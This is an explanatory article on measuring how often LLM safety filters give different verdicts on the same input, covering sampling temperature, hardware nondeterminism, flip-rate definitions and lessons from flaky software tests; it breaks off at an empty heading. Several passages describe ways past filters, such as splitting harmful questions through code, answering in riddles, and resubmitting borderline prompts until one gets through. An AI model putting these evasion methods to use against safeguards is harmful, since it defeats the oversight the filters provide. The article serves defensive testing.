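# Testing AI safety filters whose verdicts vary on the same input

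## What does it mean for a safety filter's verdict to be random?

A safety filter is the part of an AI product that reads a user's request, or an AI model's reply, and decides whether to block it. Developers also call it a guardrail or a guard model. The filter is often a large language model (LLM), like the chatbot it protects, but usually smaller. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs such automated checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When the biology filter flags a request, the product sends it to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

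An LLM filter can block a request and then allow an identical one a minute later, because of randomness in how the model picks its words and small numerical differences in the hardware. A single test run therefore shows what the filter did once, not how often it would block the same request over thousands of submissions.

### Where filters sit and how they reach a verdict

A filter can sit in front of the main model and read only the request, or behind it and read only the reply, and each kind misses some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that used both. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through innocent-looking computer code, so that the request filter saw only fragments. Others got the model to answer in riddles or with substitute names for chemicals, which the reply filter could not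 interpret without the question. The replacement filter reads the reply together with the request while the main model is still writing. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000. The rate per query roughly halved, though the ratio is quite uncertain because the second count is only two.

The simplest filters output a label. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one built at Meta. Its instructions contain a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to check. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. The same model checks both requests and replies, with only the wording of the instructions changed.

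Other filters give a score, which the product compares with a threshold. Any label filter can become a score filter, because a language model assigns a number to every word it might write next. If it assigns u to "unsafe" and s to "safe", the probability of "unsafe" rather than "safe" is e^u / (e^u + e^s). In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used this conversion to test existing filters, then trained their own, which scores severity from 0 to 100. A strict platform blocks scores of 20 and above, a moderate one 40 and above, and a loose one 60 and above.

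A growing number of filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two such models. They reason from a written policy included in their input, so a company can change the rules without retraining the filter. This takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that goes to its reasoning filter.

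A filter's verdict does not always follow from its written reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found filters that identified a harmful intent in their reasoning and then labelled the text safe. The designs also overlap. FlexGuard writes a rationale along with its score, and Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained a single model that can reason first or answer directly, depending on a marker in the prompt. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a filter that reasons inside the network without writing the reasoning out.

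### Block probability

An input x is one exact text, and a run is one submission of that text to the filter, with the filter's version and settings held fixed. The block probability of x, written p(x), is the share of runs that would end in a block if the text could be submitted endlessly.

Each run of the filter on an input x is like one toss of a weighted coin that lands on "block" with probability p(x) and on "allow" with probability 1 − p(x). The weighting can differ from input to input. If a filter always gives the same verdict when run repeatedly on the same input, p(x) is either 0 or 1 for every x.

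A filter's block probability, p(x), can differ widely from its score. Suppose a filter computes a probability of 0.7 that a text is unsafe. If the product draws the label at random with that probability, p(x) is 0.7. If the product instead blocks everything above 0.5, and the score is the same each time, p(x) is 1. With a fixed threshold, if the score varies slightly between runs, only inputs that score near the threshold can change verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern for a model that scores whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Over five passes, about 3% of the cases in one set changed verdict at least once, and all of those cases had an average score within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

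To measure the randomness of the filter alone, a tester must keep the text fixed. If the filter reads replies, the tester has to resubmit saved replies, because the main model may write a different reply each time it receives the request, and the results would then include the model's variation as well as the filter's. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge graded the same saved replies five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them. But when the same models wrote fresh replies to the same prompts in two separate rounds, one model came out 3 percentage points less safe than the baseline in one round and 5.5 points safer in the other.

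The filter blocks input x with probability p(x), and it can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a run on which it allows a harmful input, so a harmful x produces a miss with probability 1 − p(x). A false alarm is a run on which it blocks a harmless input, which happens with probability p(x). The miss rate is the share of runs on harmful inputs that end in a miss, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs on harmless inputs that end in a false alarm. A test run passes if the verdict is correct, so a run on which a harmful request gets through the filter is a failed run. The pass rate is the share of test runs that pass.

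Lowering the filter's threshold reduces one of the two mistakes but increases the other, because the filter catches more harmful text and also more harmless text. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general hypothesis that any reduction in misses makes a system less useful or less convenient. Anthropic openly accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later retrained the filter so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. A pass rate that mixes harmful and harmless inputs hides this trade-off, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

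### Two filters with the same average

Suppose a team tests two filters on the same 100 harmful inputs. Filter A blocks each one with probability 0.95. Filter B always blocks 95 of them and never blocks the other 5.

If each input is run once, B's pass rate is exactly 95%. A will score about 95%, perhaps 93% one day and 97% the next. A single set of results is therefore not enough to tell the two filters apart.

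Running every input a second time distinguishes A from B. Two independent runs on the same input disagree when one blocks and the other allows. The probability of this is the disagreement rate, 2p(1 − p). For A it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so nine or ten of the 100 inputs should change verdict, while none will for B.

If the team submits each input ten times, filter A blocks a given harmful input on all ten runs with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. It therefore allows about 40 of the 100 harmful inputs through at least once. With filter B, the number stays at 5. In general, a harmful input with block probability p gets through at least once in k runs with probability 1 − p^k.

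| Submissions of each input | Inputs A allows at least once | Inputs B allows at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | 5 |
| 10 | about 40 | 5 |
| 25 | about 72 | 5 |
| 100 | about 99 | 5 |

The total number of misses can't be used to tell A and B apart, because over 1,000 runs A misses about 50 times and B exactly 50. But B's misses are all on the same five inputs, while A's are scattered.

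If filter A has a 5% chance of passing each of 100 harmful requests on every attempt, and filter B always passes the same five and blocks the other 95, which filter is worse depends on whether the sender can retry. Someone who sends one of the requests once, picked at random, has a 5% chance of getting it past either filter. Someone who can keep trying will eventually get any of the 100 past A, after 20 attempts on average, but will only ever get five past B, each on the first attempt. B also looks easier to repair, since its failures are always the same five requests.

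If the average block probability over 100 inputs is 0.95 and each input is run ten times, the expected number that get through at least once is between 5 and about 40, regardless of how the probabilities vary across inputs. A and B are the two ends of this range. Measuring the pass rate with one run per input doesn't narrow it.

The formula 1 − p^k assumes that the runs are independent and that nobody stops the sender. A product that suspends an account after three blocks keeps k small. Caching can instead hide variation from a test: if the system stores its first verdict and returns it on every later run, an inconsistent filter looks consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache when it had an LLM judge 82 cases a second time, and the two verdicts matched on 71.

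Evaluators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) use the same arithmetic under the name pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares this with the probability that all k attempts succeed and finds gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) rejects the measure for agents, but it seems right for measuring an attacker's chances against a safety filter, because the attacker often needs only one success.

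### The average, the spread and the worst input

A statement such as "the filter has a 95% pass rate on harmful inputs" gives the average of p(x) over the test inputs, or an estimate of it. It leaves out the lowest p(x) and how much p(x) differs between inputs. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new filter blocks a particular attack technique "in over 99% of cases". That would be true if every version of the attack got through once in a few hundred tries, or if a few versions always worked.

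Averages can stay very steady while individual verdicts change. Sreedhar and colleagues ran their filters four times on each sample with some randomness switched on, and the overall accuracy score typically varied by less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter like A would look about as steady on a test of a few thousand inputs, because new misses replace old ones and the total hardly changes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), an LLM judge compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts ten times, with identical inputs each time. The same chatbot won overall in every run, but the judge's verdict changed between runs on 10 of the 50 prompts.

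Results with the same average can differ in how much they vary between inputs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from run to run on any one question than on the logic problems, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

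Measurements of safety behaviour suggest a mixture of A and B. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 20 times each. The study measured the model's own refusals rather than a filter's verdicts, and the runs covered four randomness settings, so the results do not estimate p(x) under fixed conditions, but they do show how responses to the same prompt can vary. The model refused on 83.1% of runs. It gave the same kind of response all 20 times to 68% of the prompts, while for 14.3% no single kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help) occurred in at least 16 of the 20 runs. An input is unstable if its block probability is well away from both 0 and 1, and an average does not show how many such inputs there are.

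The worst input matters most when a product handles many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each query its own probability of producing a harmful output and found that the largest such probability grows predictably with the number of queries examined. A test of a few hundred inputs will usually miss the few queries among billions that cause trouble. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) trained three threshold classifiers to detect toxic text, defined mathematical regions meant to contain harmful content, and checked whether any point in those regions scored below the threshold. All three classifiers had such gaps. The result shows that a good average doesn't guarantee a good worst case, but it is weaker evidence of how often real users would encounter a gap, because a point in one of these regions may not correspond to anything a person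 would type.

### Confidence intervals and error rates

Testers can submit an input only a finite number of times, so every measured rate is an estimate. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. Larsen found that 32% of the prompts changed verdict at least once, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.0% to 35.1%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new samples of similar prompts and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share.

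The interval accounts only for chance variation. When Larsen had a different LLM classify the responses, the share for the same model was 27.3%, below the entire original interval. More prompts would have narrowed the interval but not removed that difference.

Suppose a team will accept a filter if it blocks at least 95 of 100 harmful inputs, with one run each. Filter A, whose true average is exactly 95%, meets this bar only about 62% of the time, so the team would wrongly reject it in about 38% of tests. A weaker filter that blocks each input with probability 0.90 would meet the bar by chance in about 6% of tests, and the team would wrongly accept it. These two figures, 38% and 6%, are the error rates of the team's decision. A stricter bar would lower the 6% but raise the 38%, and lowering both requires more data.

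## Why does the same input get different verdicts, and how often?

A filter's verdict on the same input can change because the software picks the verdict word or the words of the filter's reasoning at random, or because the server's arithmetic varies slightly between runs. Developers can turn off the random picking with a setting, but the arithmetic differences remain unless the server runs special software.

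### Picking the verdict at random

The software turns a language model's scores for the possible next words into probabilities and draws a word. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by T before converting them, so a low temperature magnifies the differences between scores and makes the software draw the top-scoring word more often.

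Suppose a label filter gives a score of u to "unsafe" and s to "safe", and every other word has a negligible probability. Let z = u − s, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of "unsafe" over "safe" at a temperature of 1. The block probability is then

p(x) = e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(s/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the word with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding.

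| Log-odds z | Block probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.3 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0 |

For the input with z = 0.4, two independent runs disagree 48% of the time at T = 1 and 33% of the time at T = 0.3. Even for the input with z = 3, which the filter rates as unsafe with 95% probability, two runs disagree about 9% of the time at T = 1. Lowering the temperature moves each block probability further from 50%, which helps if the more likely verdict is correct. But the filter blocks a harmful input with z = −0.4 on 40% of runs at T = 1 and never at T = 0.

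Products that compare the score with a threshold avoid this source of variation, because they don't draw a word. But random drawing is easy to leave on by accident. One of the judges in Larsen's study of refusals ran at the provider's default temperature of 1, because the experiment's settings didn't specify a temperature.

### Picking the reasoning at random

Filters that reason before giving a verdict have a further source of variation, because the software also draws each word of the reasoning. Let c stand for one complete piece of written reasoning. The block probability is the average over all the reasoning the filter might write:

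p(x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(block | x, c).

Even if the software picks the final verdict word greedily, two runs can produce different reasoning and so end in different verdicts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter reasoning filter that reads both text and images. Once the filter had written its reasoning, the probability of the harmful verdict was almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. So for this filter, p(x) is roughly the share of possible reasoning texts that lead to "harmful". The final score is also a poor warning of instability, because a filter like this could block an input on 60% of runs and still give a score near 0 or 1 on every run.

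Having the filter rewrite its reasoning rarely changed the verdict. Na had the filter write its reasoning five times for each input, at a moderate temperature, and compared the verdicts in pairs. The verdicts differed in 2.5% of pairs for text and 7.8% for images.

One possible reason is that the model has mostly settled on a verdict before it starts to write. For *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a study of text-only filters, Na (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the moment it gives the verdict, then applied the classifier to earlier moments. The classifier's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. This suggests that the model settles early, but the average could also stay flat if confidence rose for some inputs and fell for others. The filters were also trained on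 reasoning written to support known verdicts, which encouraged this pattern. A filter that has to work through a company's long written policy might depend more on what it writes.

### Arithmetic differences at temperature zero

With the temperature at zero, the same input should always produce the same output, but often it doesn't. Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. It also reports that summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

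Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got results identical to the last bit. It found that variation in the output of language models in use is mostly not caused by the GPU combining parallel additions in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation.

The same input can get different scores because the server may process it in batches of different sizes. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, so the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in one order for a small batch and in another for a large one, which slightly changes the scores.

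These differences are tiny, and they change the output only when two words are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this on a small model with half a billion parameters. They compared its scores at 32,640 word choices when it processed each text alone and when it processed 32 texts together. The top word changed 62 times (0.19%). In all 62 cases, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other when the model processed the text alone, although only 4.3% of all the choices were that close. When they ran each text alone a second time, nothing changed.

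For a label filter, the gap between the top two scores is the absolute value of z. If the filter behaved like this small model, only inputs with z between −0.05 and 0.05 could get different verdicts at temperature zero. The filter gives these inputs a probability of about 49% to 51% of being unsafe.

The range would be wider with a coarser number format. The measurement above used FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Many models run in BF16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In a separate comparison on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 45 changes in FP16, 320 in BF16 and none in FP32, which uses 32 bits. The typical shift in the gap was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16.

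### From one changed word to a changed answer

A single changed word can change the rest of a long answer, because the model chooses each word based on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

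A filter that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" has one place where a near-tie can matter, while a reasoning filter has hundreds. The filter in the first of Na's studies wrote about 238 tokens for each verdict. If each token independently had the 0.19% chance of changing found for the small model, about 36% of the reasoning texts would diverge somewhere. This is only a rough illustration, since the two numbers come from different models, and most changes in wording would not change the verdict.

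Chat models show the same effect on safety prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran 700 attack prompts to check reproducibility. Although the prompts were identical and the decoding was greedy, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The typical differing pair matched for the first 448 characters. These were the protected model's responses rather than a filter's verdicts, but a filter that reads responses would have received different text in those cases.

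Hardware also affects a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings in BF16 and zero in FP32. With only 30 problems, each answer moves the accuracy by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. The two models that didn't write long reasoning varied less on the competition problems, with standard deviations of about 2 points.

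Yuan and colleagues also give an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model output "have" instead.

Changing the number format has an even larger effect on the wording. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPUs, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed. Repeated runs within one format were identical, so the problem is less randomness than a mismatch between the system tested and the system deployed. If a company tests its filter in one format and some of its servers run the other, borderline inputs may get verdicts that never appeared in testing.

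### Testing under realistic traffic

Repeated runs at temperature zero are less like independent random trials than runs with random sampling, because the arithmetic comes out the same every time for a given batch size, text length and type of hardware. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same pattern of differences with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three.

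The filter could therefore give the same verdict in 20 runs on an idle server at night and the opposite verdict during the day. At temperature zero, the block probability p(x) is the share of traffic conditions under which the filter blocks x, so a tester has to sample those conditions as well as repeat the input.

Testing at only one text length can also miss the effect of batching. In one set of measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching had no effect on the scores for texts of 512 tokens at any of the three batch sizes tried. For texts of 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the top two words' scores at about 54% of the choices with batches of 8 and 16, and at none with batches of 32.

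### Removing the arithmetic differences

The most direct solution is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because they avoid some of the ways of splitting work that keep a GPU busy. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after the team improved one of them.

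In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much deterministic mode slows SGLang, a popular program for running language models. The mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. It also slowed requests that didn't need determinism. With 11 requests running at once, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them required a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.

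LLM-42 is an alternative that checks the output after generating it. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, fast way, then recomputes them in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest, and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate results it stored during the fast pass, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. The user sees only tokens that have been checked.

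This works well because mismatches are rare. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the normal speed. When Gond and colleagues required repeatable answers for every request, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

Much of LLM-42's advantage comes from applying the check only to the requests that need it. A company might want every verdict from its filter to be repeatable, which would shrink that advantage. Filters that write only a label also produce little output to check. Nearly all their work is reading the input, which LLM-42 makes repeatable more simply, by not mixing the input with other users' text in arbitrary batches.

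A third option is to calculate in FP32. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, this takes roughly twice the memory and computing power. Yuan and colleagues reduce the extra memory needed by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it. FP32 makes near-ties much less likely to flip but doesn't guarantee identical results. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, accuracy on some sets of problems still varied by a few tenths of a percentage point.

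Random drawing also produces the same words each time if the software derives its random numbers from a fixed starting value, called a seed, and the scores are identical. A fixed seed alone doesn't guarantee the same words if the scores differ slightly between runs.

### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Suppose a filter gives a harmful request a z of −0.02, so the evidence for allowing it and for blocking it is almost equal. Deterministic software will allow the request every time, but only because of how the numbers happened to round. A different GPU or one extra space in the text could reverse the verdict.

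Making a filter deterministic means that each input with an unstable verdict now gets one that is always right or always wrong. In the previous section's example, this would turn something like filter A, which misses each harmful input some of the time, into something like filter B, which misses the same few every time. Attackers then can't get a blocked text through by sending it again, but an attacker who finds a text that gets through can use it as often as they like.

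They can also still retry by rewording. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic tests systematically understate risk, because rare dangerous outputs show up only when testers sample many outputs and vary the prompt. This seems right if the product itself draws words at random, since the test then describes a different system from the one people use. If the product is also deterministic, one run shows how it will respond to that exact text, but repeating the run can't show how it will respond to slightly different texts.

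The same reasoning counts against turning on a deterministic mode only for tests. Such a mode makes debugging easier and lets developers compare two versions of the software exactly, but the resulting pass rate measures a configuration that no user will encounter.

### What counts as a change

Several studies have measured how often verdicts change, and most report a "flip rate", but they don't all define it the same way.

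For the filter that reads text and images, Na counts how often two runs on the same input disagree, which is the disagreement rate, 2p(1 − p). Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that go against the most common verdict on that input. With two possible verdicts, this is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Larsen counts the share of inputs whose verdict changes at least once in K runs. For one input, the probability of that is

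1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

As the number of runs, K, increases, this measure rises toward the share of inputs whose block probability isn't exactly 0 or 1, however rarely their verdicts change.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a filter has a 0.9 probability of blocking each input in 10% of the test set and never changes its verdict on any input in the other 90%.

| What the study counts | Reported rate |
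|---|---|
| Runs that go against the most common verdict | 1.0% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 1.8% |
| Inputs that change at least once in 5 runs | 4.1% |
| Inputs that change at least once in 20 runs | 8.8% |
| Inputs that change at least once in 50 runs | 9.9% |

All five rates describe the same filter. The disagreement rate is the easiest to compare between studies because it doesn't depend on the number of runs, but it doesn't show how many inputs are unstable. A disagreement rate of 2.5% could mean that 5% of the inputs have a block probability of 0.5, or that 26% have a block probability of 0.95, with the remaining inputs always getting the same verdict in both cases.

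### Measured rates

The table below gives the main results and what each study counted. An LLM judge or grader is a model that evaluates another model's output, and each evaluation of the same output counts as one "run" for the judge or grader.

| Study | What gave the verdicts | Temperature | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na, text and images | A reasoning filter | Moderate | Two runs disagree | 2.5% for text, 7.8% for images |
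| Na, text only | A reasoning filter | Above 0 | Verdict changes under a majority vote over repeated reasoning | 5.08% |
| Larsen | Four chat models, refusing or complying | 0 | At least one change in 5 runs | 4.9% to 12.0% |
| Larsen | The same four models | 1 | At least one change in 5 runs | 12.6% to 23.6% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | An LLM grader of harmful responses | 0 | Two runs disagree | 4.7% |
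| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Four LLM judges comparing answers | 0 | Average rate per item over 10 runs | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Yagubyan | Two older LLM judges comparing answers | 1 | A run goes against the majority | 13.6% |

Larsen's study of safety behaviour is the most detailed. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and three other models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the same 876 prompts, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. For most of the models, the share of prompts that got more than one label across the five runs rose with temperature.

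| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all 20 runs, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. The higher figures are partly due to counting more runs.

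A filter with two verdicts would probably change less often than these numbers suggest. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts got more than one of the three labels in 20 runs. Larsen found that this fell to 17.8% with partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with it counted as refusal.

At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of the differences in wording didn't affect the label. The judge also added some variation by sometimes giving different labels to identical responses. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5's label changed. The true number may be higher, since Larsen could check only prompts with five identical responses.

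*Pinned and Still Unstable* tested four judges at temperature zero on one cloud platform, with ten runs for each comparison. On the same set of prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study didn't isolate the causes, but it suggests three possible ones: batching, differences between hardware versions, and designs in which only part of the model processes each token, with the choice of part depending on the other requests in the batch. Because all the judges ran only on that platform, the gaps between them could come from the models or from how the platform runs each one. Either way, a flip rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another's, even at the same temperature.

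Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6% is the highest among the LLM judges and graders, but it comes from an unusually difficult test. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so the inputs were not strictly identical, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever answer came first. Flip rates also varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, about three in ten questions always got the same verdict, and the worst question reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

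### Which inputs are unstable

In each of these studies, the changes are concentrated in a minority of inputs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports a flip rate of about 40% for the comparisons on which Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once, against roughly 5% for all comparisons. These rates imply that the verdict changed at least once on about one comparison in eight.

Refusals tend to be unstable when it's unclear whether the request is harmful. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm, though that last category had only 15 prompts. Prompts with alarming words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable than others, and prompts with several sentences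 were somewhat less stable, but both correlations were weak.

Larsen also found that a model was less stable on prompts it complied with more often. This is partly arithmetic, because the models nearly always refused most of the prompts, and a prompt that a model always refuses can't be unstable. But it also means that repeated attempts can work on borderline prompts. Among the 454 model-prompt pairs with at least one full compliance in 20 runs, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two. That figure includes prompts the model complied with nearly every time, so it doesn't show how many attempts it takes when a model usually refuses.

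Images seem to be harder than text, at least for the filter in Na's study, which had about three times the disagreement rate on images. Na suggests that the filter's internal representation separates harmful from harmless content less clearly for images than for text. If so, more images would fall near the borderline.

Very little of this evidence concerns filters in commercial use. Only Na's two studies measured safety filters directly, and both tested research filters of similar design on public test sets rather than real traffic. Larsen measured whether chat models refuse, which involves writing a whole response rather than a verdict. The judges had to choose between two answers, often of similar quality, which probably produces more close calls than asking whether a typical request is harmful. But an attacker may search for borderline inputs, and a filter could be much less stable on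 those than on any of these test sets. A developer who wants to know how often a particular filter changes its verdict will have to measure it on the inputs the filter is likely to receive and the servers that will run it.

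## What can be learned from research on flaky software tests?

A flaky test both passes and fails on unchanged code. Researchers have studied why this happens, how often, and how many reruns it takes to notice. Their measurement methods carry over well to safety filters, but the usual remedy of rerunning a failed test and accepting any pass does not, because it would hide the misses that the filter's developer needs to count.

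### Causes of flaky tests

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for fixes to flaky tests. They examined 201 fixes from 51 projects and identified the cause in 161 cases. In 74 of these, the test started an operation and didn't wait properly for the result. One test paused for two seconds to let a server respond, and failed whenever the server took longer. In another 32 cases, parallel parts of a program interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on what other tests had left behind.

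Random numbers and floating-point arithmetic are the main sources of variation in an LLM filter, but they caused only four and three of the 161 cases respectively, so the list of causes is of little direct use for filters. The data on fixes are more relevant. About 24% of the fixes changed the program rather than the test, and 94% of those corrected a real bug, so more than a fifth of these flaky tests had pointed to a fault in the program. The share should be much higher for a filter, since most of the variation comes from the filter itself.

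### How many reruns it takes to notice

In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (2020), Lam, Winter and colleagues ran the tests of 44 Java modules 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests. More than half of them failed on fewer than 0.5% of runs, and the rarest failed once in 4,000. A test that fails on 0.5% of runs has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

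For *FlakeFlagger* (2021), Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 projects 10,000 times each, which took more than five years of computing time. They found 811 flaky tests among 22,245. They estimated that 10 runs would have revealed 26% of these flaky tests, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%. Even 10,000 runs did not reveal every flaky test. An earlier study had identified 70 flaky tests in the same versions of some of these projects, and only 28 of them were flaky in the new runs. The earlier study used different computers, which may also explain some of the difference.

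These percentages describe Java tests, and filters may have quite a different mix of rates. But they show why ten correct verdicts out of ten are weak evidence that a filter always blocks an input. If the filter misses the input once in 4,000 runs on average, ten runs will almost certainly not reveal this, while someone who can submit the input 4,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it through.

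Reruns are also not always independent. Lam and colleagues could compare failure rates across test orders for 98 of their tests, and for 70 of these the rate depended significantly on the order. One test failed in 39% of runs when run alone but in 11% when run within the full suite, because earlier tests had triggered a process that speeds up Java code. Three others failed in about half of their runs because they reserved network ports and never released them. After about 50 runs on one machine, the ports ran out and every later run failed. A cache or a rate limit could similarly make one run of a filter affect later ones.

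Lam and colleagues recommend running tests in many different orders a few times each, rather than in a few orders many times each. The equivalent for a filter is to spread repeated runs of the same input over different traffic conditions.

Rerunning every test takes a lot of computing time. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically evaluating flaky test detection techniques*, estimated that finding 158 flaky tests among 89,668 by running each up to 2,500 times would take one processor core 1.6 years. Their alternative uses a machine learning model to predict how likely each test is to be flaky, then reruns only those with uncertain predictions. This cut computing time by an average of 88% across three rerunning methods. A filter's developer could similarly concentrate repeats on inputs that score near the threshold, but this wouldn't work well for reasoning filters like the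 one Na studied, whose final scores are almost always near 0 or 1.

### Failures that occur together

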